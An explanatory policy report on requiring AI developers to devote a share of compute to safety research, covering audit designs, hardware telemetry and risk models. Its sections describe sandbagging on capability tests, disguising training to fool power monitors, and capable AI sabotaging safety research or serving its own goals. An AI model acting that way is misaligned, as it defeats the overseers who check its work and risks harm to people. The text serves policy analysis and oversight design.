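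Jobs on a large cluster normally pass through a scheduler, the software that assigns chips to them. A developer could require a label and a project number for every job before the scheduler starts it. These labels are more trustworthy than ones staff assign at the end of the quarter, when they know how far the company is from its target. Anthropic based its estimate for one week in July on its own sorting, which is adequate for a voluntary disclosure but too weak for a legal duty.

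Auditors would also need an account of what each label covers. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that gives each activity's purpose, cost and compute, the calculation behind those figures and the evidence for any estimates. They would let developers leave out work that only reduces risks to society and does not improve capability, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Developers would have to justify each exemption in a form an auditor could check.

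Under a safety share, only this exempt work would count as safety spending. The strict wording would avoid most disputes about spillover but also exclude much of the work on human feedback and scalable oversight.

If a developer misses its share, a flat fine could cost it less than complying. If the required share is 5 percent of compute, costing $500 million a year, and the fine is $50 million, a developer that did no safety research would save $450 million. It would make more sense to require the developer to make up the missing compute or pay its full cost into a fund, much as India does with unspent money for social projects. The debt should be a percentage of compute rather than a number of chip-hours. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, the chip-hours it owes for a 5 percent shortfall equal only 3.5 percent of its compute one quarter later.

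Developers that falsely label spending as safety work should face a heavier penalty than those that honestly report a shortfall. Otherwise, a larger fine for falling short would give developers more reason to relabel other spending as safety, just as a larger tax cut gave Chinese firms in the InnoCom programme more reason to relabel other spending as R&D.

The AI Futures Project lists several possible auditors, including a government agency, independent firms certified by the government, and representatives of rival developers. Rivals would know best where to look, but they would also gain the most from seeing a competitor's work. The group thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice if penalties were harsh enough, but it would prefer auditors with roughly the access of a privileged employee.

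Casper and colleagues recommend revisiting thresholds and accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months. The AI Futures Project would adjust minimum shares according to measurements of capability, including tests of unreleased models. Developers would then have a reason to make their models do badly on those tests. The group thinks auditors could detect this by training a model on the tested tasks to see whether its score jumps, and by using AI systems to search research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

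### Auditors who judge the work

In the most direct design, auditors decide whether each project counts as safety research and estimate how much it also advances capabilities, and the government adjusts the required share in response. The AI Futures Project prefers publication but considers this design competitive. Its success would depend heavily on what the auditors could see.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently assessed the risk that leading developers could lose control of their AI systems. One of its evaluators described the process on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Every question to the companies needed an obvious link to that risk, which ruled out open-ended requests, such as asking for a detailed description of a company's training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. The companies could redact what they had shared, so for months only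 a few people at METR could discuss all of it. A friend of the evaluator compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

An audit of a safety share on those terms would mostly repeat the developer's own labels. Auditors would need to read job records and code, and to question researchers without getting the developer's approval for the questions first. Even then, they would have to decide cases on which experts disagree, and a developer with billions of dollars of compute at stake would contest the close ones.

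### Work that developers must publish

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would require developers to publish the work they do with their safety compute, which avoids most disputes over what counts as safety research. A developer that used this compute for capability research would be spending its own compute on results its competitors could also use. Auditors would mainly have to check that the work was published, which is much easier than deciding what kind of research it was.

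The minimum share would start at around 5 percent of all compute and could later rise to about 25 percent. Developers could also meet it by donating compute to non-profits. They would publish the results of every job and, by default, all the code. The government could approve some exceptions in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could also ask auditors to let them withhold other material case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and have instructions to ensure that researchers still disclosed any capability progress.

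Publication lowers the payoff from disguised capability research, though probably not to zero. Suppose a more efficient training method would be worth $50 million to the developer if it stayed secret, and $10 million if rivals could copy it. The developer has to use the compute for published work either way, so it would still gain $10 million more from the method than from a safety project that earned it nothing. The developer could also profit from the method before publishing it, so the rule would need a publication deadline. And if the method worked only with the developer's secret architecture, rivals would gain little from reading about it.

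Still, outsiders could see what the developer had chosen to do. Planned Obsolescence makes a similar argument for a far more radical plan, in which developers would open all their AI research to one another and the public. Researchers at competing companies would have both the expertise and the incentive to point out violations. The post acknowledges that this would destroy very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. Publishing only the safety work would sacrifice far less, but rivals could not use it to check whether the developer had counted its total compute honestly.

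### The arithmetic of a 25 percent minimum

In the AI Futures Project's example, customers get 70 percent of compute, published safety research gets 25 percent and capability research gets 5 percent. The safety research also advances capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so the spillover rate *k* is 5/25, or 0.2. Effective capability effort (*E = C + kS*) is therefore 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 10 percent of compute, double the official share. Capability would advance as if developers gave customers 90 percent of their compute and spent the rest on capability research.

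A government that knew *k* could use it to set the safety minimum. If customers get 70 percent of compute, safety and capability research divide the other 30, so *C* = 30 − *S*. To hold effective capability effort at 10 percent, the government needs *S* = 20/(1 − *k*). The minimum is therefore 20 percent if *k* is 0, 25 percent if it is 0.2, 28.6 percent if it is 0.3, and the whole 30 percent if it is one third. If *k* is higher than that, no safety minimum can hold effective effort to 10 percent, and the government would have to move compute to customers instead.

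This makes errors in *k* serious. If auditors estimated *k* at 0.2 and it was really 0.4, effective capability effort would be 15 percent instead of 10 percent.

Publication could increase or reduce spillover. It should discourage the projects with the most commercial value, but it also lets each developer use the others' results. Suppose three equal developers follow the example and none of their discoveries overlap. Each could gain the equivalent of 15 percent of its compute from spillover instead of 5, which would raise its effective effort to 20 percent. Real research overlaps a great deal, so the true figure would be lower. But developers not bound by the rule, including Chinese ones, could use the published work without giving up any compute.

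### Payments to an outside fund

A fund would take the choice of projects away from developers. Each developer would pay a fixed percentage of its compute bill, and the fund would give the money to universities, non-profits and other independent researchers. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has similarly asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so a 5 percent levy on that spending would have raised about $450 million from that company alone, and a 25 percent levy about $2.2 billion. Independent safety researchers could hardly absorb that much money quickly. Some of it would probably go into higher pay for the same people, as Goolsbee found with American research spending.

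A levy in money is easier to audit than a donation of compute. If an hour of chip time costs a developer $1 and it charges customers $2, it could report a $50 million expense as a $100 million donation. The advantage of donated compute is that the developer can no longer use those chips for capability research. A developer that pays in cash could raise more money from investors and leave its capability work untouched.

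A government would also have to keep itself from diverting the fund to other uses. An AI safety fund with billions of dollars in it would be as tempting to divert as the electricity research money that Brazil used to hold down power bills.

### Four tests of the three designs

Padding means filling a quota with low-value jobs. It differs from relabelling because the jobs may really be safety research, just not worth doing.

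| Problem | Auditors classify | Developers publish | Outside fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Depends on auditors' access and judgement | Less profitable, except in withheld work | Developers have nothing to relabel, but grant applicants do |
| Padding | Auditors can reject jobs if the rule lets them judge value | Outsiders can see it, but the rule allows it | The fund can refuse to pay |
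| Work that needs secrecy | Stays inside the company | Needs exceptions | Outsiders need secure access |
| Relevance to current models | High | Falls if developers keep their latest code out | Falls if outsiders have only older models |

The publication rule is most vulnerable to padding. A developer could run the same jailbreak test thousands of times with slightly different wording and publish every result. Outside researchers could complain, but the developer would have met its minimum. The option to donate compute helps, because a company that has run out of good projects can give the compute to someone who has one. Auditors could also ask independent researchers to review a random sample of jobs and disallow those with no plausible value, though this would bring back some of the discretion that the publication rule is meant to avoid.

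Some safety work is dangerous to publish, such as a technique that gets past every model's safeguards or a detailed test of whether a model can help make a virus. Safety test questions can also lose their value once public, because they may end up in the training data of the models they are supposed to test. Under the publication rule, auditors would have to decide how much of this work to withhold and whether the withheld part advanced capability. They would face the same classification problem, but for a much smaller share of the work.

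The AI Futures Project concedes that strict publication rules could make safety work less useful. If developers had to release all the code and every intermediate result, they might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them. Researchers would then study systems unlike the ones most likely to cause harm. Looser rules keep the work relevant but make it easier for developers to hide capability research.

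Auditors who classify work inside the company handle secrecy and relevance best, and a fund protects best against developers relabelling their work. A mixed rule might therefore work better than any of the three alone. Developers could publish by default, show auditors any work too sensitive to publish, and pay into a fund for any compute they could not use well. This would be more complicated to run, but a regulator would deal with only a few companies.

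### What instruments can verify

Auditors can check some of a developer's figures without relying on its records, because different kinds of computation leave different physical traces. Training involves running data through a model, calculating how to change its internal settings to reduce errors, and updating those settings. Inference, which is the use of a trained model to answer questions or do other tasks, involves only the first step.

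In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, to detect training. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and improving the detector. Its accuracy averaged 92.2 percent on types of disguise it had not encountered before, but ranged from 43 to 87 percent on the hardest types. The method also needs protection against tampering, because a developer that controls the chips could falsify the readings.

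Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided false readings by clamping a probe around a chip's power cables. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed small training updates with a lot of inference. A detector that had not seen this disguise caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time. After they added a rule for the brief drop in power during an update, it caught the disguise at least 98 percent of the time. The disguises they tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which would itself deter some developers. But they tested only one chip, and a regulator would need physical access to use the probe.

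Harmless work can also look like training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) used a power meter to test five loads that were not training, including customer requests that arrived in regular bursts, and all five scored as training. One was a decoy that imitated the way a training run alternates between computing and communication. The decoy could look like training even to a probe on the chip, because it performs the update and then discards the result. Under most rules, this would only waste an inspector's time, but under a safety share, a developer could report the decoy as a safety experiment.

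An inspector might do better by checking whether a job matches its description. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) trains a detector only on the work that an operator has declared, then flags anything that looks different. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests recording a chip's power use while an inspector reviews the code, then checking later use against that record. It warns that operators could easily fool many such methods, for example by running training 20 percent slower. It expresses more confidence in limiting the connections between groups of chips, because a large training run must move a lot of data between them.

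None of these instruments shows what a job is for. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests and training it to write better code can produce very similar traces. The instruments cannot even reliably separate research from customer service, because capability research also uses inference, for example when AI agents write code for new experiments.

Small errors also matter more for a share than for a ban. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly flagged about 3 percent of non-training work as training. If customers used 70 percent of a developer's compute, all for inference, the detector would wrongly flag about 2.1 percent of the developer's total compute. That is about two fifths of the 5 percent allowance for capability research in the AI Futures example.

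Auditors could also repeat a sample of jobs to check the recorded results. This is one of four groups of tools in Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The other three are meters in data centres, secure mechanisms inside chips, and AI inspectors that read confidential records, give a minimal answer and then lose their memory of what they read. If a developer had falsified the records of 100 jobs and auditors repeated a random 2 percent of all jobs, they would have an 87 percent chance of picking at least one with a false record. But repeating an accurately recorded job cannot show that it was safety research or worth doing.

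Fist and colleagues think none of these tools is mature, and report that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. They think a government could enforce domestic rules today through the threat of legal action, and that the tools matter more for agreements between countries that do not trust each other. For a domestic safety share, then, technical checks would be most useful for catching false totals and false job records, but people would still have to judge the purpose of the work.

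### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord sets no minimum share of compute, money or staff for safety research.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole process. A developer could satisfy all four whether it gave safety research 1 percent of its compute or 20 percent.

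The accord also has no common auditor or testing method. It commits the companies to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on a shared format for reporting compute. The outside auditors could then check the figures, although their current job is to assess whether safeguards work. The government could also take this up. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a new federal task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

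### Other instruments

A risk ceiling would make relabelling and padding pointless, because a developer would get credit only for lowering its risk. In the AI Futures Project's version, several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk, and the government would combine their estimates using the same weights for every company. The group's rough example is a ceiling of 1 percent a month on the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. That limit is not cautious, because three companies that each ran that risk for 18 months would together create about a 42 percent chance of a takeover.

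A ceiling also does well on secrecy and relevance, because assessors could examine secret work on current models. Its weakness is still that nobody can check the estimates. The AI Futures Project also worries that a ceiling on near-term risk would give companies too little reason to fund research that pays off much later. A safety share could complement a ceiling by protecting that research.

Compulsory insurance would leave risk assessment to an insurer, which loses money if it gets the risk wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. An insurer with access to confidential work could charge developers less if they take real precautions and give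 no discount for padded research. A jointly owned insurer might also pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone, since it would benefit from fewer accidents at all of them.

Insurance can also make companies careless, because someone else pays for part of the damage. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced policies to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that also destroyed the insurer, so the worst risks would still need another rule.

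Public grants to independent researchers avoid relabelling by developers, and competition for the grants should limit padding. Secrecy and relevance are harder to deal with, for the same reasons as with an outside fund. Fist and colleagues suggest that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, could instead pay for the compute used by safety teams inside the leading developers. That would keep the work close to current models, but a developer might then cut its own safety budget by the same amount. The think tank wants the centre to have at least $84 million a year for all its work, while Anthropic's safety compute probably cost several times that in just the first half of 2026.

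Fist and colleagues propose that officials first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them, rather than impose a share now. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from the risky work to serving customers, new applications, safety research or defences for society. Their illustrative threshold is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.

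This would avoid the cost of a safety share if the dangers never appeared. But once a developer crossed a threshold, officials would face the same problems of relabelling, padding, secrecy and relevance, and have less time to solve them. The AI Futures Project recommends piloting a safety minimum early, partly because the details of the publication rules will take practice to get right. Fist and colleagues want developers to publish how they divide their compute but oppose requiring it by law. If developers declined, officials might have to start building the accounting system after one had crossed the threshold.

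## How much a safety share would reduce risk

No AI developer has yet worked under a binding safety share, so nobody has measured how one affects risk. OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute came closest, but by most accounts the team it was meant for never got it. The evidence comes from economic models, which depend heavily on numbers the modelers chose, and from indirect signs of how much more useful work safety researchers could do.

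### A model of one developer

Gan's model is the most detailed. It covers a single developer during a period of very fast progress, which begins when AI can do all of the developer's software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. The period lasts 18 months if nothing slows the developer down. The developer gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

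The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Some of the risk, called state risk, builds up each month the developer spends at a given level of capability. The rest, called step risk, comes with each advance in capability, however fast or slow. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers all later risk by the same proportion. A discovery therefore reduces less of the total risk the later it comes, since it applies to nearly all of the risk in the first month and very little in the last.

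In symbols, the risk per month is

*λ* = (*a* + *bv*) × *e*^(−*N*)

Here *a* is the state risk at the current level of capability, *b* is the step risk per unit of progress, *v* is the speed of progress and *N* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *N* halves all later risk. The sum of *λ* over the period is the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

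Safety knowledge grows each month by 0.086 × *y*(*s*), where *s* is safety's share of all compute and

*y*(*s*) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s*/0.05)

The developer's rate of learning, *y*, is 1 at the starting safety share of 5 percent. Half of that comes from learning that needs no dedicated safety compute, such as what the developer finds out by studying the models its customers use. The other half grows with safety compute, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the share to 10 percent raises *y* to 1.21, so the developer learns about a fifth faster. Quadrupling it to 20 percent raises *y* to only 1.5.

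In the main example, Gan calculates how much compute customers could give up for safety if they may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the period. That value rises with the square root of their compute, so their share can fall from 45 to 35.2 percent, because √(35.2/45) is 0.885. Safety's share then rises to 14.77 percent and *y* to 1.36. After 18 months the developer has 2.11 units of safety knowledge instead of 1.55, so the monthly risk at that point is 43 percent lower. The benefit is smaller in earlier months because the extra knowledge has had less time to build up. Over the whole period, the cumulative hazard falls by 38 percent, from 1.39 to 0.86, and the probability of a catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

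### The assumptions behind the result

The 75 percent is an assumption from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI will progress and how hard it will be to control. The extra safety compute cuts the cumulative hazard by 38 percent whatever the starting probability, so it lowers a probability of 25 percent to 16.3 percent, 10 percent to 6.3 percent, and 5 percent to 3.1 percent. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, though Gan argues that the probability should be higher in a model that assumes a full-speed race to expert-level AI.

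The assumed productivity of safety research matters more for judging a share. Gan set it at 0.086 so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project also gives a figure of 40 percent, but as a ceiling on risk that independent assessors would enforce, which is a different policy from a pause. If a pause would cut the probability only to 50 percent, safety research must be less productive, and the same 14.77 percent share would leave a 62.9 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 57.7 percent.

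Gan also kept the underlying dangers fixed and cut the productivity of safety research to a quarter of its original value. The probability of a catastrophe at full speed is then 97.9 percent. A safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it only to 96.8 percent, so a bigger share helps least when a catastrophe is most likely.

The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, perhaps because an expert-level AI that people still control can help them control its successors. If the danger instead continues at full strength and fades only as safety knowledge grows, the 14.5 percent share lowers the probability from 99.98 percent at full speed to 99.25 percent. If the danger continues at a quarter of its strength, the share lowers the probability much more, from 95.6 to 84.7 percent.

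### The leading proposals in the same model

Gan does not report results for giving safety a third of research, but the model's equations can be solved for that case. A developer could meet that share by moving compute to safety from capability research, or by taking it from customers and leaving capability research unchanged. The last three rows of the table are calculations from the equations, and the bottom row includes a spillover rate of 0.2.

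| Allocation | Capability | Safety | Customers | Length of period | Probability, from 75% | Probability, from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 50% | 5% | 45% | 18 months | 75% | 25% |
| Gan's main example | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 18 months | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| One third of research, taken from capability | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% | 20 months | about 47% | about 12% |
| One third of research, taken from customers | 50% | 25% | 25% | 18 months | about 46% | about 12% |
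| AI Futures Project's example | 5% | 25% | 70% | 28 months | about 19% | about 4% |

On these assumptions, a one-third rule would remove more than half of the cumulative hazard, however the developer met it. The reduction would be much smaller if safety research were less productive than it is in the model.

The last two rows have the same safety share, but the probability of a catastrophe is 46 percent when capability research gets half of the compute and 19 percent when it gets a twentieth. The smaller capability share slows progress, which gives safety researchers ten more months to learn before AI reaches the end point. About half of the reduction in risk in the AI Futures Project's example therefore comes from the slowdown rather than the safety share.

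Under all three calculated allocations, customers would lose more than the 11.5 percent of services that Gan allows in the main example, and the reduction in risk has to be weighed against that loss.

### When capability research should pay

Gan compares taking safety compute from capability research with taking it from customers, measuring how much risk each removes per unit of customer services lost. In the main example, a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more risk than one taken from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to grow. But each percentage point taken from capability research also delays the end of the period by 0.11 months. Customers then wait longer for better models, and perhaps for the compute freed from capability research when the period ends.

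If customers can use all of that freed compute, their share jumps from 35.2 to 95 percent at the end. The value of their services rises by √(95/35.2) − 1, or 64 percent, so delay sacrifices a lot of value. If they can use only their original 45 percent, perhaps because the developer built its data centres for training, the rise is only 13 percent. The break-even point is a rise of 34 percent, above which taking extra safety compute from customers loses less value than taking it from capability research. Capability research should contribute too if the rise is smaller. If customers can use only 45 percent at the end, the best constant allocation cuts capability research to 40.7 percent and gives safety 14.3 percent. The probability of a catastrophe falls to 54.8 percent, with a delay of a little over a month.

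The answer changes for developers that start with more than 64 percent of their compute in capability research. The compute for extra safety work should then come from capability research, however much compute customers can use, because taking a percentage point from such a large share causes little delay. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that Anthropic should make room for extra safety work by slowing capability research. The conclusion is tentative because the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and existing safety work, so the share for capability research could be below 64 percent.

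As customers lose more compute, each further unit is worth more to them. Once they have given up about 30 percent of their services, taking compute from capability research loses less value than taking more from customers, even if customers could use all the compute that the research would free at the end.

Most safety shares would leave this choice to the developer. A company that wants to stay ahead of its rivals would probably protect capability research and ration its customers while still complying. A minimum share for customers, like the one in the AI Futures Project's proposal, would prevent this.

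### Why spillover is the costliest unknown

A legislator would have to choose a share before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tests how much this ignorance worsens the outcome by trying 13 versions of the model. In some, safety research is less productive. In others, part of what researchers learn from weak AI models doesn't apply to stronger ones, and in three, safety research also advances capability at a spillover rate of 0.2.

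In the ten versions without spillover, a fixed share chosen in advance does almost as well as the best constant share chosen with full knowledge. At the 11.5 percent limit on lost services, their catastrophe probabilities differ by at most 0.15 percentage points. With spillover, the difference can reach 5.9 points.

A regulator who doesn't know about spillover does worse mainly because it requires too little safety compute. Spillover itself hardly raises the risk under a fixed share. With safety at 14.5 percent, the probability of a catastrophe is 58.7 percent with spillover and 58.1 percent without it, because the extra safety compute adds the equivalent of only about 2 points of capability research to the existing 50. But the faster progress also brings customers better models sooner, so they lose less than the regulator had allowed for. A regulator who had known this would have required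 more safety compute for the same loss of services, lowering the probability of a catastrophe to about 53 percent.

Spillover does little direct harm under a modest safety share, but the same rate does far more under a rule designed to slow AI down by holding capability research to a small share. In the AI Futures Project's example, spillover doubles the effective share of capability research from 5 to 10 percent. Since speed in Gan's model rises with the square root of research compute, capability would advance at about 44 percent of full speed instead of 32.

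### The dispute over timing

The AI Futures Project's more basic objection to constant shares is that most of the extra time comes while models are still weak, when it is least useful.

Gan's equations support the first part of this. If the developer cuts capability research from 50 to 25 percent of compute, the period lengthens by 4.1 months, and 3.7 of those months come before the halfway point in capability. Weak models speed up research very little, so the developer spends most of the 18 months on the first half even without the cut. By the second half, its compute has grown so much that a smaller share hardly slows it.

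Gan finds that safety compute should come early. The best plan funded by customers starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and lowers the share in stages to 5 percent by the halfway point. Customers lose no more than under the constant share of 14.77 percent, but the probability of a catastrophe falls to 51 percent instead of 57.7. A simpler plan, with 25.8 percent for safety during the first three tenths of the period and 5 percent afterwards, lowers it to 52.1 percent. If the probability starts at 25 percent, the best plan lowers it to 13.8 percent, compared with 16.3 under the constant share. When the limit on lost services is loose enough to justify slowing capability research as well, most of the slowing should also happen near the start.

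This follows from a few assumptions that the AI Futures Project would reject or at least doubt. The most important is that a month of safety research yields the same knowledge whether the developer has a weak model or a strong one. Stronger models make capability research ten times as fast in Gan's model, so it seems odd that they don't help safety research at all. Gan calculates that safety compute should grow relative to customers' compute only if safety research becomes more than 3.2 times as productive over the period, and perhaps not even then. A tenfold improvement would meet that condition. The AI Futures Project gives no figure for how much more a late month of safety research is worth, so neither side has shown that it is right.

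Another assumption is that early discoveries keep their full value. If researchers learn to control a weak AI system but half of that protection is gone by the time the strongest one arrives, early work is less valuable. The model also assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the number of chips. Five percent of the developer's compute is eight times as many chips at the end of the period as at the start, but in the model it produces no more knowledge. If the number of chips matters, the case for spending early is weaker.

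The AI Futures Project itself points out that late research has a drawback, because AI systems clever enough to do much of the safety research may also be able to sabotage it, or to train their successors to serve those systems' own goals. The group also concedes that extra time with weaker models can be valuable if competitors would otherwise steal or copy the stronger ones.

The group also proposes that developers use an AI system for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The group estimates that this would allow faster progress than its compute minimums while models are weak and slower progress once they are strong. A government could combine this rule with a safety share, which would set the amount of safety research while the nine-month rule slowed progress during the dangerous period.

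Gan and the AI Futures Project recommend nearly opposite schedules. Gan's best plan starts high and falls to 5 percent, while the AI Futures Project's starts at about 5 percent and rises. They are easier to reconcile than they look, because Gan's plan starts only when AI can do all of a developer's software engineering. The median forecasts of AI Futures Project members put that between 2027 and 2030. A government could try out a low share now and have the rule working in time to set a high one when that period begins.

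### What competition changes

In Gan's model, the developer does what the regulator asks, and the rival enters only as a deadline. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models several firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster when AGI arrives.

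If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

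This adds to the case for a common rule, since firms in this position might all prefer a slower race. According to UChicago Harris, the model also implies that if one firm convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too. A credible safety share at one developer could then improve safety at others. OpenAI's pledge was a poor test of this because it was too vague for anyone to rely on.

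Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If few firms are competing, it also lowers the risk of disaster when AGI arrives, because they spend some of the money on safety, but it raises that risk if many are competing. A subsidy that developers could spend as they liked might therefore increase the risk when there are many firms, and a rule that fixed the share spent on safety would be more useful in that case.

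Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not estimate these effects for real companies. The policies they study include mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public competitor, so the case for a mandatory safety share has to be inferred. A public project that put safety first could have some of the same effect by giving private firms a reason to be more careful.

### How much spending the risk could justify

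A safety share sets safety spending at a fixed fraction of what developers spend. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead starts from the risk and asks how much of GDP people should give up to reduce it.

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding which safety measures are worth their cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP while responding to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the people infected or at risk, depending on how one counts.

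How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. A rough version of the formula is

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where *s* is now the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones uses cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 percent for the risk and 180 years of consumption for the value of a life. Multiplying them gives 1.8 percent of GDP.

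The full calculation gives much larger numbers. It assumes that there is a single 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of ten years, that money could remove half of this risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If future generations count for nothing, the best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Counting one future generation the size of the present population raises the best share to 29.5 percent of GDP.

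Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. But it was zero in 33 percent of them, where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. In the main example, the best amount falls to zero if spending is a fifth as effective.

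*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches an estimate of similar size using a different method. It finds that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, indefinitely, to avoid disaster, even if its probability were as low as 1 percent. That figure is the value of removing the risk completely, whereas Jones tries to allow for spending that only partly works.

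The proposed safety shares are small compared with these figures. One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, while a quarter of Anthropic's compute bill, at the rate of early 2026, is about $4.5 billion. But Jones counts anything that lowers the risk, including measures by governments and the public, and has no data on how effective any of it would be. The calculation is good evidence that a worthwhile safety programme could be very large, but it cannot show that safety researchers could usefully spend $300 billion.

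### Whether safety research can absorb more

Nobody has measured how quickly the returns to extra safety spending diminish. In Gan's main example, nearly tripling safety compute makes the developer learn 36 percent faster. If the returns to compute diminish more steeply, with an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the developer learns only 12 percent faster. If nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, the gain is 7 percent. Gan tests both variations when comparing taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research, and the evidence rules out neither variation.

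Some evidence suggests that safety researchers could use more compute than they have. The AI Futures Project points out that some lines of research need a lot of it, either for experiments in advance or to monitor models while they run. The compute shortage at OpenAI's superintelligence team is another sign. But 5 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have given each of that team's last 25 or so members the equivalent of 3,400 top-end chips, and it is hard to believe that so few people could have used them all well.

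The supply of researchers is probably the tighter limit in the short run. The rapid growth in safety papers suggests that many more researchers can now do some kind of safety work, but they are unevenly spread, with far more in interpretability than in control or in tools for verifying how developers use their chips. Part of a sudden increase in funding would go to higher pay, as happened in other sciences. Much of the rest might go to the crowded fields, where there are more people to hire, even if a dollar would do more good in the neglected ones.

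AI systems could ease the shortage by doing some of the research themselves. OpenAI planned this in 2023, and in July 2026 safety got a larger share of Anthropic's AI-run research than of its total research compute. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the 2026 paper that tested methods against ten known failures, is encouraging about such work, but the main limitation is that researchers must already be able to measure the fault. An AI agent can then try thousands of fixes and see which ones work. People still have to find the fault first, because the agent has no score to improve until someone has recognised the problem.

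AI agents that can do safety research can also do capability research, so automation does not favour safety by itself. But it makes the division of compute more important. While research depends mainly on scarce human experts, a developer can give safety a quarter of its chips and still put nearly all its best people on capability. As AI agents do more of the work, a share of compute more closely matches a share of the research.
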